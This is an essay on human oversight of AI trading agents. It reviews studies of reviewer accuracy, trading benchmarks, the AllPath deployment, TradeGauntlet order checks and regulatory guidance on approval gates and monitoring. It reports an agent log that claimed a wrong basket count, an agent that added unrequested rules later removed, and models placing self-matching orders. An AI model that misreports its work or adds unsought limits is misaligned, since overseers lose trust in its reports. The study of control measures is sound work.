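Giving the reviewer better information may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one study, people and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempted tasks wrong. One participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

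The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With 12 people per study, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

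A reviewer of trades faces the same temptation when an agent's written reasons sound sensible, and those reasons may not be the real ones.

### How well current agents trade

The case for a veto also depends on how good the agent is. In *StockBench* (2025), Chen, Yao and colleagues gave language models daily prices, company data and news, and had them trade US shares over several months. Most struggled to do better than buying and holding the shares, though several earned more or kept their losses smaller. Models that did well on tests of financial knowledge did not necessarily trade well.

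Fan, Yang and colleagues tested six models in *AI-Trader* (2025) on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. The agents had to find and check market news on their own. Most earned poor returns and managed risk badly. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it traded.

In autumn 2025, Nof1 gave six leading models \$10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. After about two and a half weeks, two had made a profit and the other four had lost about 30% or more. One short run per model is weak evidence of which model is best, but the size of the losses shows how much risk the agents took. In 2026, Barton and colleagues' second fleet also lost money.

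The benchmarks used models from 2025, and AI labs have since released much stronger ones. If an agent has no advantage and half of its trades win, the break-even accuracy in the earlier example falls to 52%. That is easier for a reviewer to reach, but the owner might do better by holding an index fund instead of using the agent and reviewer.

### A live agent with and without approval

Benchmarks usually let agents trade without human intervention, so they can't measure what a reviewer adds. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that ran first with human approval and then largely without it. The agent's main account used simulated money and live market prices. A second account copied the operator's real holdings but sent no orders.

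Each of AllPath's strategies is a file that gives the reason for a position and the rules for buying and selling. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the files. It can change the reasons and the rules, but it can't switch a strategy on or off or give it more authority to trade.

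From 11 to 27 August 2026, every change that the nightly review proposed needed the operator's approval. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, changes took effect automatically once code had confirmed that the file had not changed since the agent drafted its revision, that the version number had gone up, and that the agent had altered only the permitted parts.

The operator approved four of the six changes proposed in the first period. One corrected a serious mistake in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The file expressed the target holding as 0.2, meaning 20% of the account, but capped purchases at a holding "below 12", intended to mean 12%. The code read 12 as 1,200%, so the cap had no effect. The agent found this error itself, and the operator only approved the correction.

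The operator vetoed the other two changes. Chip shares had risen far above the prices at which the agent planned to buy, so the agent proposed buying closer to the current price. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Both proposals had passed every code check, since the code could not be used to settle a disagreement about the market. Zhang does not report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the vetoes prevented losses or blocked gains.

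In the second period, 56 changes took effect, each within about two minutes. When a human had to approve changes, a decision had taken a median of 8.8 hours, and up to 80.7 hours over a weekend. The code checks rejected none of the 56, but related code blocked three outdated drafts, which came from the operator's chats with the agent, from replacing newer ones.

Human review continued after the approval gate was removed. The agent added 19 rules without approval, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of those removals concerned the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies at once, so the 11 removals were not separate disagreements. Zhang points out that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. But with real money, a bad rule could have affected trades for a week before anyone removed it.

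Some of the worst faults got past both the code and the approval screens. Four strategies stayed in draft for days, so their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system sent a reply without an order number, and AllPath recorded it as a submitted order. Five single-use rules were used up on trades that never happened. The operator discovered this by reading the journal. An approval gate shows a person only the proposals that reach it, so it can't reveal that an order is missing.

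A single deployment proves very little. The operator was also the study's first author, had no money at risk in the main account, and watched different markets in the two periods. Two vetoes out of six are compatible with a long-run veto rate from about 4% to 78%. A safeguard that would have restored human approval after a large loss was never used. Zhang therefore does not claim that either arrangement was safer. The study does show that a person can object to a change that passes every mechanical check, and that both the person and the checks can miss serious faults.

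### What order checks prevent and what they cost

Code can also veto individual orders, and the veto condition applies here too, because rejecting a good order blocks a gain. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model made a decision every minute for 12 minutes. In half of the sessions it had to buy 40 lots (units of the traded asset) cheaply, and in the other half it acted as a market maker.

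A surveillance program that looked for several patterns of suspicious trading raised no alerts in the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match, a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. Self-matches can make a market look busier than it is. In these sessions, they happened when a model placed a new order that crossed one of its own waiting orders. Without order checks, Sonnet had self-matches in 12 of 60 market-making sessions and Haiku in 3 of 240.

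The order checks reduced the alerts to zero, which was inevitable because one of them rejects any order that would trade against the account's own orders. The result therefore showed that the check worked, but it was not evidence that the models had learned to behave better.

The full set of checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading, the volume it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that the checks rejected, only 16 would have been self-matches. Another 63 broke a limit on the number of different prices at which the account could have orders waiting. That limit guards against a form of deception in which a trader places many orders, planning to cancel them later. Neither model triggered an alert for this kind of deception. A firm could recover some of the lost trades by dropping the limit, but it would then have less protection if a different model tried this.

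Nandi and colleagues also tried adding one sentence about proper conduct to the instructions. Without order checks, Sonnet's market-making sessions with an alert fell from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30, and its trading results did not clearly worsen. Haiku traded less with the added sentence, with no detectable reduction in its few alerts. An instruction that reduces alerts for one model may only make another trade less, so a firm has to retest its instructions when it changes models.

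### Missing safeguards and fast decisions

Many published agents lack even simple controls of this sort. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had public code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A model may misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

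None of the seven code releases could send orders to a broker, so anyone using them for real trading would have to add that function and could add limits at the same time. US brokers must also apply their own pre-trade controls. The findings therefore describe what builders get when they copy these designs and do not show that every agent in use lacks limits.

Wang and Saxena also compare how quickly different kinds of trading have to react to a sudden shock, from less than 0.1 milliseconds in high-frequency trading to about 10 seconds for a strategy that trades daily. TradingAgents, one of the designs they reviewed, takes more than 240 seconds to make a decision, so it would miss even the 10-second deadline by nearly four minutes. Waiting for a person to review its proposal would add to the delay.

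In a simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash that otherwise followed a fake headline, and stopped agents from deepening a crash that had already begun. The pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. The design of a limit matters, because a simple rule that sold each agent's holding after a 3% loss made the simulated crashes much worse.

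### The case for human accountability

Regulators and the industry's own standards body think firms still need people, even if people are too slow to approve many trades and often worse at judging them. Most of what these bodies ask for, however, is different from approving every trade.

The Financial Markets Standards Board's *AI in Trading* (February 2026) draws on discussions with the board's members. The board is a private body that sets standards for wholesale markets, where banks and other large institutions trade. The report found that firms in these markets mostly use AI for parts of a larger system, such as forecasting prices. The board knew of no wholesale firm that used generative AI to trade directly or let a trading system run without human supervision.

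FMSB wants every AI system to have named human owners, one responsible for the code and another for how the business uses it. The owners need alerts, performance figures and a way to intervene. Limits on price, order size and positions should sit outside the AI, where it can't change them. As models become harder to explain, FMSB advises firms to focus on monitoring the models' output. It gives the example of a price forecast, which a firm can later compare with the actual price even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

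This advice is sensible, but FMSB also concludes that there is no clear need for separate rules on AI, and its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to follow any such rules. FMSB also leaves out ordinary investors, who already use language models to trade through brokers such as Robinhood, often without approving each transaction.

Regulators give human judgement a larger role. In the speech *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, called human expertise and judgement essential. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set threshold, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Under the final guidance, published on 15 October, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval (CNA, *Global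 financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). The board also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The guidance is not binding. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the board accepted in its June draft that people can't practically monitor every decision an agent makes, and recommended using AI to help monitor other AI. Industry participants also told the Bank of England that existing controls were under strain, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

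The argument for accountability holds even if vetoes are unprofitable. The veto condition covers only the firm's own gains and losses, and an agent may find a profitable trade that misleads other investors. A reviewer is right to block such a trade, even though this lowers the firm's profit. Someone also has to answer to customers and regulators when things go wrong, and that person needs the power to prevent a repetition.

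A person can be accountable for a trading system without approving each of its trades, and someone who does approve them may not be able to judge them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that showing people a list of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability". A firm that gives a reviewer 20 seconds per trade and then blames that reviewer for a loss has not made its trading any safer.

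### Choosing what a person approves

Firms can ask a person to approve each trade, to approve changes in strategy, or only to set limits in advance.

| Arrangement | Where it works best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each trade | Few, large trades on which the person knows something the agent doesn't | Orders the agent failed to send, and small errors repeated many times |
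| A person approves changes in strategy | Rules that will govern many trades over days or weeks | A faulty order under a sound rule, and a market that has changed since the approval |
| A person only sets limits | Trading too fast for review | Bad or illegal trades that stay within the limits |

Approving each trade takes the most work. If an agent makes 200 trades a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than the US trading day. AllPath's operator and code together handled 119 proposed strategy changes in seven and a half weeks, about two a day.

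Reviewing a change of strategy also spreads the cost of review over more trades. Suppose a new rule will govern 500 trades and either gain or lose €2 on each, for a total of €1,000. Reviewing the rule once might cost €20, while reviewing every trade at €2 each would cost €1,000, as much as a good rule could earn. But approving a bad rule would lose €1,000, because every trade would repeat the mistake.

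A firm could require human approval only for large trades, as the Financial Stability Board suggests. With the agent that wins 56% of its trades, the 60% reviewer saves on average 4% of the amount each trade could gain or lose, before the cost of review. If each review costs €2, this reviewer pays for itself only on trades with more than €50 at stake. The threshold will be higher if large trades also lose more from waiting. No threshold makes the 45% reviewer worth using, because bad vetoes lose more money on larger trades.

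The firm must also decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* explains that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, distinguishes systems that act only if a person approves from those that act unless a person objects. Requiring approval is safer for a purchase that adds risk, but it could be costly for a sale that reduces risk if the reviewer is away for the weekend. AllPath deals with this by never letting its value limits block the closing of an option position, since preventing the owner from closing it would itself be dangerous.

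A firm can combine these arrangements by applying hard blocks to every order and having a person approve new strategies and the few trades that are unusually large or strange. It can then check whether its reviewer meets the veto condition by recording each vetoed trade and calculating what it would have earned.

It takes a lot of data to tell whether a reviewer is helping. In the example with 1,000 trades, the 60% reviewer's vetoes save €4,000 on average before costs, but chance alone makes the savings vary by about €2,200 either way. A firm could review 1,000 trades and still not be sure that its reviewer was helping. AllPath's operator rejected only three changes of strategy and one order in the whole study.
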